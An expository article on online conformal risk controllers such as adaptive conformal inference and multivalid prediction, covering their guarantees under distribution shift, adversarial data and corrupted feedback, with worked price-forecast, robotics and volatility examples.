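# How well online risk controllers withstand regime changes and manipulated data

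## What an online risk controller does and what can go wrong with its data

An online risk controller is an algorithm that adjusts one decision parameter after every observation to keep its average error at a target the user chooses. It usually sets the margin of error around a forecasting model's best guess. Many of these controllers are based on adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed for data whose behaviour changes over time.

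Online risk controllers are attractive mainly because they guarantee a long-run bound on the distance between the realised average error and the target, for any data sequence, even one that an adversary has picked. The guarantee holds because the decision parameter stays within a bounded range. Two limits matter a great deal when the data are adversarial. The guarantee covers only the average error, and it assumes that the controller receives correct information about its own errors.

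### The control loop

In each round t, a model predicts an outcome from the available information. The controller then supplies a threshold q_t, where a larger value means more caution. The prediction and threshold together define a prediction set, which someone uses to make a decision. After the outcome arrives, the controller adjusts the threshold.

The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold q_t. The score is a number between 0 and some maximum B that measures how badly the model's prediction fits a given outcome. For numerical forecasts, the score is usually the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, which makes the set an interval extending q_t to either side of the forecast. For classification, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the label.

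If the true outcome falls outside the set, the round is a miss and e_t = 1. Otherwise it is a hit and e_t = 0. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write the update as

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

where α is the target level, the share of misses the user will accept, and η is the step size. A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and a hit lowers it by ηα. At α = 0.1 the upward move is nine times the downward one, so the two cancel when nine hits accompany each miss, which is a miss rate of 10%. That is the entire algorithm. Note how little information it consumes: one bit per round, hit or miss.

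The 2021 version of ACI, by Gibbs and Candès, keeps a list of recent scores, uses one of their quantiles as the cut-off, and updates the level of that quantile, whereas the threshold form updates the cut-off itself. The step size is therefore a probability in the 2021 version and a score in the threshold form, so Gibbs and Candès's 0.005 is not directly comparable with a step size for the threshold. In both versions, a large step follows changes quickly but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow, while with a very small step the method hardly adapts.

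*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) runs the same update but replaces e_t with a general loss, of which misses are a special case. The loss could be, for example, the share of pixels in a depth image whose true distance lies outside the predicted range. It must be bounded, and it must be below the target when the prediction set contains everything and above the target when the set is empty. The offline counterpart, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), also requires that the loss never rise as the set grows.

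### Why a threshold from old data stops working

The obvious alternative is to choose the threshold once, from past data, and keep it fixed. Split conformal prediction does this and has a proven guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure. The user fits a model on one half of the data and computes its scores on the other half, called the calibration data. The user then sorts the m calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold. This set contains the truth with probability at least 90%, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces wide sets.

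The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of the old and new data together stays the same under any reordering. This holds for independent draws from a single distribution and for draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among itself and the 99 old scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old score.

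Time-ordered data often violate this. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, which puts the threshold near 0.36. Then the market becomes more turbulent and every error doubles, so the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The old threshold now covers only 0.36/0.8 = 45% of outcomes. The miss rate rises from 10% to 55% and stays there as long as the turbulence lasts, because the procedure doesn't use the misses to adjust the threshold.

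Real data behave like this too. On records of Australian electricity use, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction (the share of its prediction sets that contain the true value) dropped far below the 90% target over a substantial stretch of time. They also derived an upper limit on the lost coverage. To compute it, they measure how much the joint distribution of the whole sequence changes when one calibration point is swapped with the new point, then average that change over all calibration points. The limit is zero for exchangeable data.

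Refreshing the calibration data is not always enough. In Gibbs and Candès's test on daily stock volatility, the comparison method kept its level fixed at 10% and recomputed its cut-off every day from the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years. It still failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A few volatile months are a small part of a five-year window, so the cut-off adjusts late.

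### A price forecast, worked by hand

Suppose a lending service accepts a digital token as collateral and runs as a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose machines must all compute identical results. Such a program cannot look up the token's market price itself, so it depends on outside parties to report it. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) studies controllers for this kind of price feed.

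Each hour a model forecasts the token's next price, the controller puts an interval around the forecast, and the service lends against the lower end of the interval. An hour later the outside parties report the price. The score is the size of the forecast error divided by $100 and capped at 1, so B = 1. The service accepts misses in one round out of ten (α = 0.1) and uses η = 0.05, which Feldman and colleagues mention as an example. The threshold starts at 0.400, so the interval initially extends $40 either side of the forecast.

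| Round | Forecast | Interval | Reported price | Score | Result | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $960 to $1,040 | $1,052 | 0.52 | miss | 0.400 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.445 |
| 2 | $1,050 | $1,005.50 to $1,094.50 | $1,030 | 0.20 | hit | 0.445 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.440 |
| 3 | $1,035 | $991 to $1,079 | $1,071 | 0.36 | hit | 0.440 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.435 |

Seven more hits would bring the threshold back to exactly 0.400, with one miss in ten rounds. The threshold returns to its starting point because the update adds up past errors. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, a 2023 paper on borrowing tools from control engineering, describes the update as an integrator for this reason. After three rounds, the target allows 0.3 misses and one has occurred. The excess is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 above its starting point.

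The size of the error in round 1 did not affect the new threshold. If the price had been $1,900, the threshold would still have moved to 0.445.

### Four kinds of trouble

The loop above can fail at several points, and a defence that works at one may do nothing at another. The useful questions are who moves first, what that party can see, and what it can alter.

A regime change is a lasting change in the world, such as when a large exchange fails and the typical forecast error jumps from $20 to $60 and stays there. Gibbs and Candès name new legislation and major world events as causes of such shifts in financial data. These events are not aimed at the controller and do not depend on the forecast or the threshold, so the order of moves within a round doesn't matter. The true prices change, and so does their relation to the forecast, but the reports of those prices remain correct.

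An opponent can also control the true data. In the price example, a trader does this by moving the market with real trades. Park and colleagues describe a simplified attack in which a trader spends $2,000,000 on 5,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which raises its price on one exchange from $400 to $1,733. A deposit of 375 ether, which secured a loan of $100,000 a moment earlier, now secures $433,333. The trader takes the loan and sells the 5,000 ether back. People could trade at every price the exchange reported during the attack.

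Data from such an attack is true if the forecast target is the price on that exchange, since the trade changed that price, but it is a false report if the target is the value of ether across all markets. Park and colleagues take the second view and treat the affected exchange as a manipulated source.

The standard model for such opponents is the adaptive adversary, who sees the past rounds and chooses the next data in response. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) specifies the order of moves. The controller's side first commits to a score function, which the adversary may observe. The adversary, who can see all earlier inputs, scores and thresholds, then chooses how the next input and outcome will be generated. The controller sets its threshold after that, and the outcome comes last. Moving before the threshold is set does not handicap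 the adversary against the basic update, because that update involves no randomness. Anyone who knows the starting value, α, η and the record of hits and misses can compute q_t in advance. After the three rounds in the table, the trader knows that a price just over $43.50 from the forecast will produce a miss. However, the trader cannot make the controller record a miss as a hit.

False or missing reports are that kind of interference. The reporter acts after the price is set and may have seen the forecast, the interval and the true price, but can alter only what reaches the controller. In round 1, the true price is $1,052, a miss. If the reported price is $1,035, the controller records a hit and lowers the threshold to 0.395, whereas a correct report would have raised it to 0.445, a difference of one full step size. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and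 Simeone, 2026) models this with two indicators, the true miss e_t and the reported one, which may differ in any round. The paper lists malice as one cause of corrupted feedback, along with transmission errors, faulty sensors and careless annotation, which can occur without anyone seeing the forecast, the interval or the price.

Reports can also be incomplete. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a setting in which the controller always finds out whether it missed but receives the true outcome only after a hit. The basic update still works in this setting because it only uses whether the controller missed. Rounds with no report at all are a bigger problem. If reporters tend to drop out in the hours when the price leaps, a controller that skips rounds without reports will leave the most important misses out of its count.

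The remaining problem is sources that react to the threshold. Suppose the outside party is a dealer who sells the token at the price it quotes, and the service buys without further checks whenever the quote lies inside the interval. Before quoting, the dealer sees the interval of $960 to $1,040, so it asks $1,039 instead of $1,005. The quote is a genuine offer, so nobody has falsified anything. The controller records a hit and lowers its threshold, but the service has overpaid by $34.

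Such a strategic source can usually alter only its own quotes, and it does so to make money, not to change the miss rate. The dealer sees the current interval before it quotes, whereas the adversary of Bastani and colleagues sees every past threshold but must choose before the controller sets the current one. Seeing the interval first gains the dealer little against the basic update, because anyone with the record of hits and misses can compute the current threshold anyway. But the dealer's response to the interval makes past data unreliable for judging other thresholds. It would have quoted a different price if the interval had been narrower, so the record of quotes cannot show how many misses the narrower interval would have had.

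## Why the long-run guarantee holds for any data sequence

An opponent who knows the current threshold can choose when to cause a miss, but cannot cause one at every step indefinitely. Every miss raises the threshold, and once it reaches the maximum score B, the prediction set contains every possible outcome. The proof of the long-run guarantee uses this fact to bound the number of misses. Gibbs and Candès proved the guarantee for the version of ACI that adjusts a quantile level. The proof for the version that adjusts the threshold is shorter and needs only school algebra.

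### The proof

Assume that every score lies between 0 and B, and that the starting threshold q_1 does too.

The threshold rises only after a miss. A miss means the score was above q_t, and no score is above B, so q_t was below B. The rise is η(1 − α), so the threshold always stays below B + η(1 − α).

The threshold falls only after a hit. A hit means the score was at most q_t, and no score is negative, so q_t was at least 0. Each hit lowers the threshold by ηα, so it never drops below −ηα.

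These limits form a band of width B + η, slightly wider than the range of the scores. Now add up the updates. Each round changes the threshold by η(e_t − α), so after T rounds

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η · Σ(e_t − α)

The sum on the right is the number of misses minus αT, the number of misses that the target allows. Call it the excess. Both q_{T+1} and q_1 lie in the band, so they differ by at most B + η, and therefore

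|misses − αT| ≤ (B + η)/η

Dividing by T shows that the realised miss rate is within (B + η)/(ηT) of the target. This completes the proof, which uses no probability. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, which derives the bound in threshold form, stresses this point. The bound holds for every individual sequence of scores, not just on average or with 95% confidence. If the data are random, it holds for every possible outcome.

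The same limit also applies to any T consecutive rounds, because the threshold is always in the band.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, as in the price example, the excess is at most 1.05/0.05 = 21 misses. Over 1,000 rounds, 21 misses is 2.1 percentage points, so with a 10% target the miss rate must fall between 7.9% and 12.1%. Over 100 rounds, it is 21 points, and the miss rate could be as high as 31%. With η = 0.005, the excess can reach 201 misses, which is 20.1 points even over 1,000 rounds.

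Knowing where the threshold starts tightens the bound slightly. In the price example, the threshold starts at 0.400 and must stay between −0.005 and 1.045, so the controller can exceed its allowance by at most 12.9 misses and fall short of it by at most 8.1.

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 on the level scale and started at 10%, so the guarantee allows an excess of 181 misses. The guaranteed gap shrinks to one percentage point only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years. On the four stocks they plot, ACI's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected from independent rounds with a 10% chance of a miss. The guarantee alone would have allowed a miss rate of about 50% in such a window, so the good short-run coverage reflects how those stocks behaved, not the guarantee.

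Gibbs and Candès argue that no proof could give a much smaller bound without assuming something about the starting value. For example, if the right threshold is 0.9 and the controller starts at 0.4, it has to climb 0.5. With η = 0.05, that takes ten more misses than the target rate allows.

A larger step shrinks the bound, and a user who knows the number of rounds in advance can calculate the step needed for a desired gap. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, do this for a test on 6,397 wines and find that a guaranteed gap of one percentage point requires a step of about 0.014 on the level scale. A much larger step is a bad idea. With B = 1 and η = 1, the excess can never be more than two misses, but each miss raises the threshold by 0.9, nearly the whole range of the scores. Researchers are still working on how to choose the step. *Efficient conformal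 prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings instead of relying on one.

### An opponent who sees the threshold first

Suppose a trader in the price example can read the threshold and then move the true price as far as necessary. Any price $100 or more from the forecast gets the maximum score of 1. The trader moves the price that far whenever doing so will cause a miss.

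The first 14 rounds are all misses, and the threshold climbs from 0.400 to 1.030. At that level no price can cause a miss, so the next seven rounds are hits, which lower the threshold to 0.995. The trader can then cause one more miss, which raises the threshold to 1.040, and has to wait through nine hits before causing another. From then on the trader gets one miss in every ten rounds, exactly the target rate. The excess peaks at 12.8 misses, just under the limit of 12.9.

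Knowing the threshold helped the trader reach that limit but not exceed it. The proof relies on the fact that no round can produce a miss when the threshold is at B or above, or a hit when it is below 0. This holds no matter who chooses the outcome or what that person knows. The guarantee for split conformal prediction fails against an opponent who sees the fixed threshold, because the opponent can choose a score above it every time.

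The protection has a drawback, though. While the threshold is at 1 or above, the interval includes a price of zero, so a service that lends against the lower end of the interval lends nothing.

### What breaks when a condition fails

The guarantee requires bounded scores. Without the $100 cap, the trader could move the price just outside the interval in every round. Each miss would raise the threshold by the equivalent of $4.50, the trader would move the price further out, and the miss rate would stay at 100% for as long as the trader could afford it.

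The scores don't need a fixed maximum. Summing the updates shows that the gap between the miss rate and the target is exactly |q_{T+1} − q_1|/(ηT), which still goes to zero if the threshold grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if the largest score so far grows like √T, the gap shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T. As *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* points out, the user needs to know B only to calculate the bound, not to run the update.

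When scores are unbounded, the original ACI uses the rank of each new score among past scores, which always lies between 0 and 1. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* instead makes the threshold a steeper function of the excess. Once the excess passes a limit, the threshold becomes infinite and forces a hit. This limit may grow over time, as long as it grows more slowly than T. Both methods keep their guarantee only because they can output an infinite set.

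The guarantee requires a setting that is always safe. Suppose the lending service limits its intervals to $80 either side of the forecast because it considers wider ones useless. A trader who moves the price $90 from the forecast every hour then causes a miss every hour. The threshold keeps rising, but the interval can't widen any further, so the guarantee no longer holds. The opposite extreme, where the set is empty, matters less for safety because without it the controller might miss less often than the target, but not more often.

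The guarantee applies to the true miss rate only if the feedback is truthful, because the e_t in the sum is whatever the controller records. If someone reports every miss as a hit, the controller lowers the threshold in every round. The threshold keeps falling even after it passes zero, because the step of the proof that rules out hits when the threshold is below zero no longer applies. The recorded miss rate is then 0% while the true one is 100%.

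**Prompt feedback.** A fixed delay does much less damage than a false report. If each report arrives D rounds late, the threshold can keep rising for D more rounds after it passes B, so the band widens to B + (D + 1)η. This width includes the effect of reports that have not yet arrived. With η = 0.05 and a delay of ten rounds, the excess is at most 31 misses instead of 21. The gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the excess is bounded only if the delay is.

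The simple counting argument also requires a fixed step size. When the step varies, the movement of the threshold equals a weighted sum in which some misses count more than others, so steps that decay over time need a separate argument. In most of its experiments, *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* uses a varying step, equal to a tenth of the largest recent score. It notes that the basic bound doesn't directly apply there and relies on its more general result instead.

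### Losses other than misses

The proof does not require e_t to be 0 or 1. Feldman and colleagues call their version for general losses rolling risk control. Their theorem assumes that the set contains everything when the parameter is above some value M and nothing when it is below some value m. Since the loss is under the target for the full set and over it for the empty set, the parameter falls whenever it is above M and rises whenever it is below m. Between m and M, the loss can behave in any way.

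If the loss lies between −b and b, one update moves the parameter by at most 2ηb. The parameter stays in a band of width M − m + 4ηb, so the average loss is within (M − m + 4ηb)/(ηT) of the target. The paper's main text omits the division by η, which makes the bound look 20 times tighter at η = 0.05, but the proof in the appendix includes it. The bound applies only to the average, so many small losses can offset rare, severe ones.

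Feldman and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings that pairs colour images with measured distances. A neural network estimates how far each pixel is from the camera, and the controller puts an interval around each estimate. The loss is the share of pixels whose measured distance falls outside the interval, with a target of 20%. The researchers trained the network on the first 6,000 frames, then switched on the controller and updated both after every frame. They chose a step size of 0.2 by comparing ten candidates on frames 7,001 to 8,000. On frames 8,001 to 10,000, the intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average.

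That almost exactly matches the target, but the intervals were 18.04 metres wide on average, and the theorem puts no limit on width. The average over the whole image also hid poor coverage in the centre, where a driver would most need accuracy. In 17% of frames, the intervals covered less than 60% of the central 50 × 50 pixels.

Feldman and colleagues addressed this by adding a second loss, which is 1 when coverage of the centre drops to 60% or less, and a second parameter to keep that loss at 10% on average. The larger of the two parameters sets the width of the intervals. Over ten trials, the rate of centre failures fell to 9.9%, and coverage of the whole image rose to about 85.6%, well above the required 80%. With several losses, the general guarantee is only that each average loss stays at or below its target in the long run, because the loss that requires the widest intervals pushes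 the others below their targets.

### Decisions without prediction sets

Prediction sets are often used to make decisions, but the controller can also adjust the decisions directly. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same update to a parameter that sets how cautious a decision is, such as the weight a robot gives to staying away from people.

A setting that is always safe can be difficult to find. Prediction sets have one, since a set can always include every outcome. A robot has no such option, and even its most cautious plan may need a few moments to take effect. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore require a weaker condition, which they call eventually safe. It requires a setting q_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if the parameter stays at q_safe or above for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is no higher than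 the target, whatever the data.

The proof changes only slightly. One update moves the parameter by less than η, so to get more than Kη above q_safe it would have to spend the K preceding rounds above q_safe. But the average loss over those rounds is at most the target, so the parameter cannot have risen over them. It follows that the average loss after t rounds exceeds the target by at most

((q_safe − q_1)/η + K)/t

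for any t of at least K, as long as the starting value is not already more than η above q_safe. With K = 1 and q_safe = B this is essentially the upper half of the earlier bound. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) uses the same condition and the same bound for systems of several agents.

Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that an eventually safe setting may not exist in some applications. Their robot experiment illustrates this. A simulated robot crosses a busy area in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows real pedestrians from above, and the target is an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. They compared their controller with a planner that uses ACI to put prediction sets around the pedestrians' future positions and avoids those sets.

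The ACI planner took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at every step size tested. Some collisions happened because its prediction sets became so large that the robot had nowhere to go, so it stood still and pedestrians walked into it. The full set always covers the pedestrian's position, but it doesn't prevent a collision if the robot is standing in the pedestrian's way.

The direct controller crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at its three larger step sizes. At the smallest, it collided even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. One video with one start and one goal is weak evidence for a difference in speed, but the collision shows that meeting this target does not make the robot safe.

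The other two experiments are simulations with an obvious safe setting. In the first, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the controller sets the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. The safe setting is to stop the belt, since no grasps can then fail. On average over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, the controller kept the failure rate within 5% and did as well as a method given the right speed from the start, while two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the limit. In the second, a stock-trading simulation, the safe setting is not to trade. The controller held losses to the chosen limit of 25% a year even when the return forecasts were worse than having no forecasts, although some other strategies earned higher returns in that case.

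### Where the robustness comes from

None of these proofs uses the forecasting model or the way it produces scores. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström make this point about ACI. Their abstract states the guarantee for any method whose sets are nested, meaning that a set for a higher confidence level always contains the set for a lower one, as in conformal prediction. They go on to explain that the proof needs only the full set at one extreme and the empty set at the other. The sets in between could be completely random, so they don't have to be nested.

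A predictor can meet the long-run guarantee without being useful. For a target miss rate of 10%, it can ignore the data and output the set of all possible outcomes with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10%. It misses in 10% of rounds in the long run, but its output gives the user no information about the outcome.

The argument for nesting is that it makes the prediction sets interpretable. Without it, a diagnostic system's 90% set for a patient could leave out "healthy" while its 70% set includes it. A doctor could not make sense of that, although ACI would still hold the miss rate at the target. ACI's resistance to adversarial data comes from the feedback loop and its two extremes. A user who sees a controller hit its 10% target over a long period therefore learns almost nothing about the quality of the underlying model.

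Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström also checked whether the conformal method makes the sets smaller. On the wine data, where red and white wines follow different patterns, they compared conformal intervals for wine quality with the ordinary intervals from least-squares regression. The miss rates were 9.94% and 9.91%, and the average width was 2.40 for both. On a set of handwritten digits, the conformal version did somewhat better, averaging 0.039 wrong labels per set against 0.051. These differences are small and come from two datasets.

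*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) generalizes the feedback argument. The threshold update is a case of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a parameter a small step in the direction that reduces a loss. Here the loss is the distance between the score and the threshold, weighted by 1 − α when the score is above the threshold and by α when it is below. With a constant step size η, the average gradient over T steps equals, up to sign, the parameter's net change divided by ηT, so it goes to zero if the parameter stays bounded or grows more slowly than T. For the threshold, this means the miss rate approaches α. For a squared-error loss, the same argument shows that predictions become unbiased on average.

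The long-run guarantee differs from low regret, the usual standard in online learning, which compares the total loss with that of the best fixed parameter in hindsight. Suppose the loss is the parameter's distance from 0. If the parameter alternates between +1 and −1, its gradients cancel out, but its loss is 1 in every round, while a parameter fixed at 0 would have no loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found this difference with random data and a constant step size of 0.2, where the average bias went to zero but the average regret did not.

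## How the average can be right while the protection is poor

A controller can meet a 10% target without using the data by outputting the full set in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the rest. Bastani and colleagues call this cheating. If the rule repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set, the number of misses always differs from the allowance by less than one. The basic controller with η = 0.05 can be off by as many as 21, so the useless rule has the better long-run guarantee.

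Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the fault as confusing how far average coverage is from the target with how far coverage is from the target in a typical round. Under the full-set/empty-set rule, the chance of covering the outcome is 100% in nine rounds out of ten and 0% in the tenth. Against a 90% target, that is 10 points too high in nine rounds and 90 points too low in the tenth. The gaps average 18 points, yet average coverage is exactly 90%. Keeping the gaps small on average guarantees good long-run coverage, but good long-run coverage doesn't guarantee small gaps. Liang and colleagues' measure only makes sense if each round has a true probability of coverage, and they assume independent rounds. Against an adversary, a user needs a standard that can be checked from the record of hits and misses.

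### Misses that all fall on one group

An ordinary controller can produce results as lopsided as that rule's. In the price example, suppose η = 0.05 and the threshold starts at 0.400. In every tenth hour, few people trade and the forecast is off by $60, while in the other hours it is off by at most $30. Nine busy hours lower the threshold from 0.400 to 0.355. The quiet hour is then a miss, which raises the threshold back to 0.400, and the cycle repeats forever.

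| Hours | Rounds | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Quiet | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The overall rate is exactly on target, so the threshold never settles higher. In every quiet hour, the service lends as if the price will stay within $35.50 of the forecast, but the price moves $60.

Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* that a controller can fail on every member of a minority group that makes up a share α of the data and still meet its target. They are concerned with groups of people, such as hospital patients of a particular age or race. In simulations designed to expose the problem, a method with only an overall guarantee reached group coverage of 70% or less, against targets of 90% or more.

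### Two stronger guarantees

Ideally, the chance of a miss would be 10% for every individual case. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) call this generally impossible and set out two weaker conditions that are still much stronger than a correct overall average.

Group-conditional coverage means that the miss rate is close to α within each group the user names, such as quiet hours or weekend hours. The groups may overlap.

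Threshold calibration means that, for each threshold the controller uses, the miss rate in the rounds with that threshold is close to α. The full-set/empty-set rule fails this badly because it never misses at one threshold and always misses at the other. The controller in the table fails too. All its misses occur at a threshold of 0.355 and none at the nine higher values, so anyone who sees the threshold can tell which hour will be a miss.

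Coverage is multivalid if both conditions hold at once, so that the miss rate is close to α for each group at each threshold.

If the groups don't overlap, the user can run a separate controller for each one. This is impractical when groups overlap, because each combination would need its own controller. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, and most of them would have too little data.

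### How MVP chooses its threshold

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm for multivalid coverage, MVP (MultiValid Prediction), takes scores between 0 and 1 and works as follows.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets. The experiments use 40, so each bucket is 0.025 wide.
2. For every pair of a group and a bucket, keep two running totals. One is n, the number of past rounds in which the case belonged to the group and the threshold fell in the bucket. The other is V, the number of hits in those rounds minus the number that the target calls for.
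3. When a new case arrives, compute an imbalance for every bucket by adding up [exp(κV/f(n)) − exp(−κV/f(n))]/f(n) over the groups that contain the case. Here f(n) is roughly √n, with an extra logarithmic factor, and κ is a constant. The imbalance is positive if the bucket has had too many hits and negative if it has had too few. The exponentials give the worst records the most weight.
4. If every bucket has had too many hits, use a threshold of 0. If every bucket has had too few, use 1. Otherwise find two neighbouring buckets whose imbalances have opposite signs, and choose at random between their shared border and a point just below it.

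Suppose the border is at 0.400, the bucket below it has an imbalance of −3, and the bucket above it has an imbalance of +1. MVP then picks 0.399975 with probability 1/4 and 0.400 with probability 3/4. In the price example, these two thresholds differ by a quarter of a cent, so the user gets practically the same interval either way, but the draw determines which bucket the round counts towards.

A hit improves the record of the lower bucket, which has had too few hits, and worsens the record of the upper bucket. A miss does the opposite. The probabilities make the two effects cancel, since 1/4 × (−3) + 3/4 × 1 = 0. Either way, the round doesn't increase the total imbalance in expectation, apart from a small correction. These corrections shrink fast enough that their sum stays bounded however long the algorithm runs.

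This argument requires the adversary to commit to a distribution of scores before the draw, though it may know the algorithm, the whole history and even the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. An adversary who saw the draw could cause a miss whenever it came out at 0.399975 and a hit whenever it came out at 0.400, so either result would worsen a record. The basic controller doesn't have this weakness, because its bound doesn't rely on chance. ACI's guarantee therefore still holds when a dealer sees the interval before quoting a price, but MVP's doesn't.

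The scores also have to be smooth, meaning that no very short interval may contain more than a small share ρ of their probability. Without smoothness, an adversary could put every score in the gap between 0.399975 and 0.400, where each one counts as a miss at the lower threshold and a hit at the upper one. In this example, that is bad for both buckets and would do as much damage as an adversary who saw the draw. Calibration can also be impossible without smoothness. If every score is exactly 0.5, any given threshold covers either all outcomes or none, so no threshold can cover 90%. Bastani and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the user can add a little random noise to the scores and can make the gap as narrow as desired with no drawback.

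### What MVP's bound is worth

For a group and bucket with n rounds, Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the miss rate and the target is at most c · f(n)/n, where

c = √(4K · gm · ln(gm)) + ρT

Here g is the number of groups, m the number of buckets and K a constant of at least 1. The last term is negligible if the scores are smooth enough. Up to the logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No algorithm can make it shrink faster, because even if every round had exactly a 10% chance of a miss, luck alone would move the observed miss rate by about 0.3/√n.

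The constant c is large, at least 24 with a single group and 40 buckets. Even for a bucket with 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 70 percentage points, and bringing it down to five would take millions of rounds in that bucket. Bastani and colleagues believe that the poor dependence on the number of groups and buckets comes from their proof, not from the algorithm. They may well be right, but the case for MVP at realistic sample sizes still rests on experiments.

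### MVP in experiments

The most direct test of group coverage used 20 years of prices for the chipmaker AMD (5,283 trading days) to predict daily volatility with a 10% target. Without groups, MVP and ACI did about equally well. ACI came slightly closer to the target, while MVP's thresholds were steadier. Bastani and colleagues then defined 20 overlapping groups, with group 2 containing every second day, group 3 every third day and so on, and added noise to each day's returns for every group the day belonged to. MVP came close to the target in all 20 groups. ACI was still accurate over all days together but fell short in most other groups, by 10–20% according to the paper.

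On simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, one of them much noisier than the rest, split conformal prediction covered too little of the noisy group and too much of its low-noise counterpart. An older method, which computes a threshold for each group and applies the largest threshold among the groups a case belongs to, covered too much of every group except the noisy one. MVP met the coverage target in every group, with narrower intervals than the older method.

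Bastani and colleagues ran an adversarial test on an artificial sequence of 5,283 scores that rises in equal steps from 0 to 0.5. Each score is larger than all the earlier ones, so split conformal prediction would miss every time. The version of ACI in this test takes its cut-off from the last 100 scores, all of which are too low, so it can cover the outcome only by outputting the full range. It did so in most rounds, and in the others its cut-off fell just below the current score. This made it behave very much like the full-set/empty-set rule. When the scores are treated as forecast errors, ACI's intervals were 1.839 wide on average and MVP's were 0.526. Intervals just wide enough to reach the outcome every time would have averaged 0.5.

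The wide intervals seem to come from the list of old scores, so this result is limited evidence against online control in general. The threshold form of the controller doesn't rely on past scores for its cut-off, and each score in the sequence exceeds the last by only about 0.0001. By calculation, not experiment, with η = 0.05 its threshold would stay between roughly 0.005 below the current score and 0.045 above it, for an average width of about 0.54. The sequence was also fixed in advance, so it didn't test MVP against an opponent who responds to its thresholds.

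When the data are stable, MVP performs almost as well as a standard conformal method. On 30,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, its sets contained 2.14 labels on average and included the true label for 90.2% of the photographs, compared with 2.05 labels and 90.5% for the standard method. MVP can even do better than split conformal prediction, because it doesn't have to reserve any data for calibration. In 500 simulated runs of 2,000 rounds, in which the model had to learn from the same data, MVP had narrower intervals and its coverage stayed closer to 90%.

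### Why low regret does not mean correct coverage

The work on gradient equilibrium showed that a controller can have the right miss rate and still have high regret, meaning a much larger loss than the best fixed threshold in hindsight. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which a controller has low regret but the wrong miss rate. The loss is again the weighted distance between score and threshold.

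In their example, the target is 50% coverage. The scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is always 0.1 below the score, whereas the best fixed threshold, 0.75, is always 0.25 away. So the controller has no regret, but it misses in every round. The same can happen with a target miss rate of 10% if the thresholds are closer to the scores. With thresholds of 0.49 and 0.99, the loss is 0.009 per round, against 0.025 for the best fixed threshold, and the miss rate is 100%. This happens because the loss depends on how far the threshold is from the score, so a narrow miss adds very little to it.

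Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret implies correct coverage if the scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the controller sets its threshold without information about the current case. Both conditions matter. Suppose a coin flip decides each round whether the case is type A, with a score of 0.5, or type B, with a score of 1. A controller that is given the type can set its threshold to 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, which recreates the example with purely random data. Any method that treats groups differently needs this kind of information.

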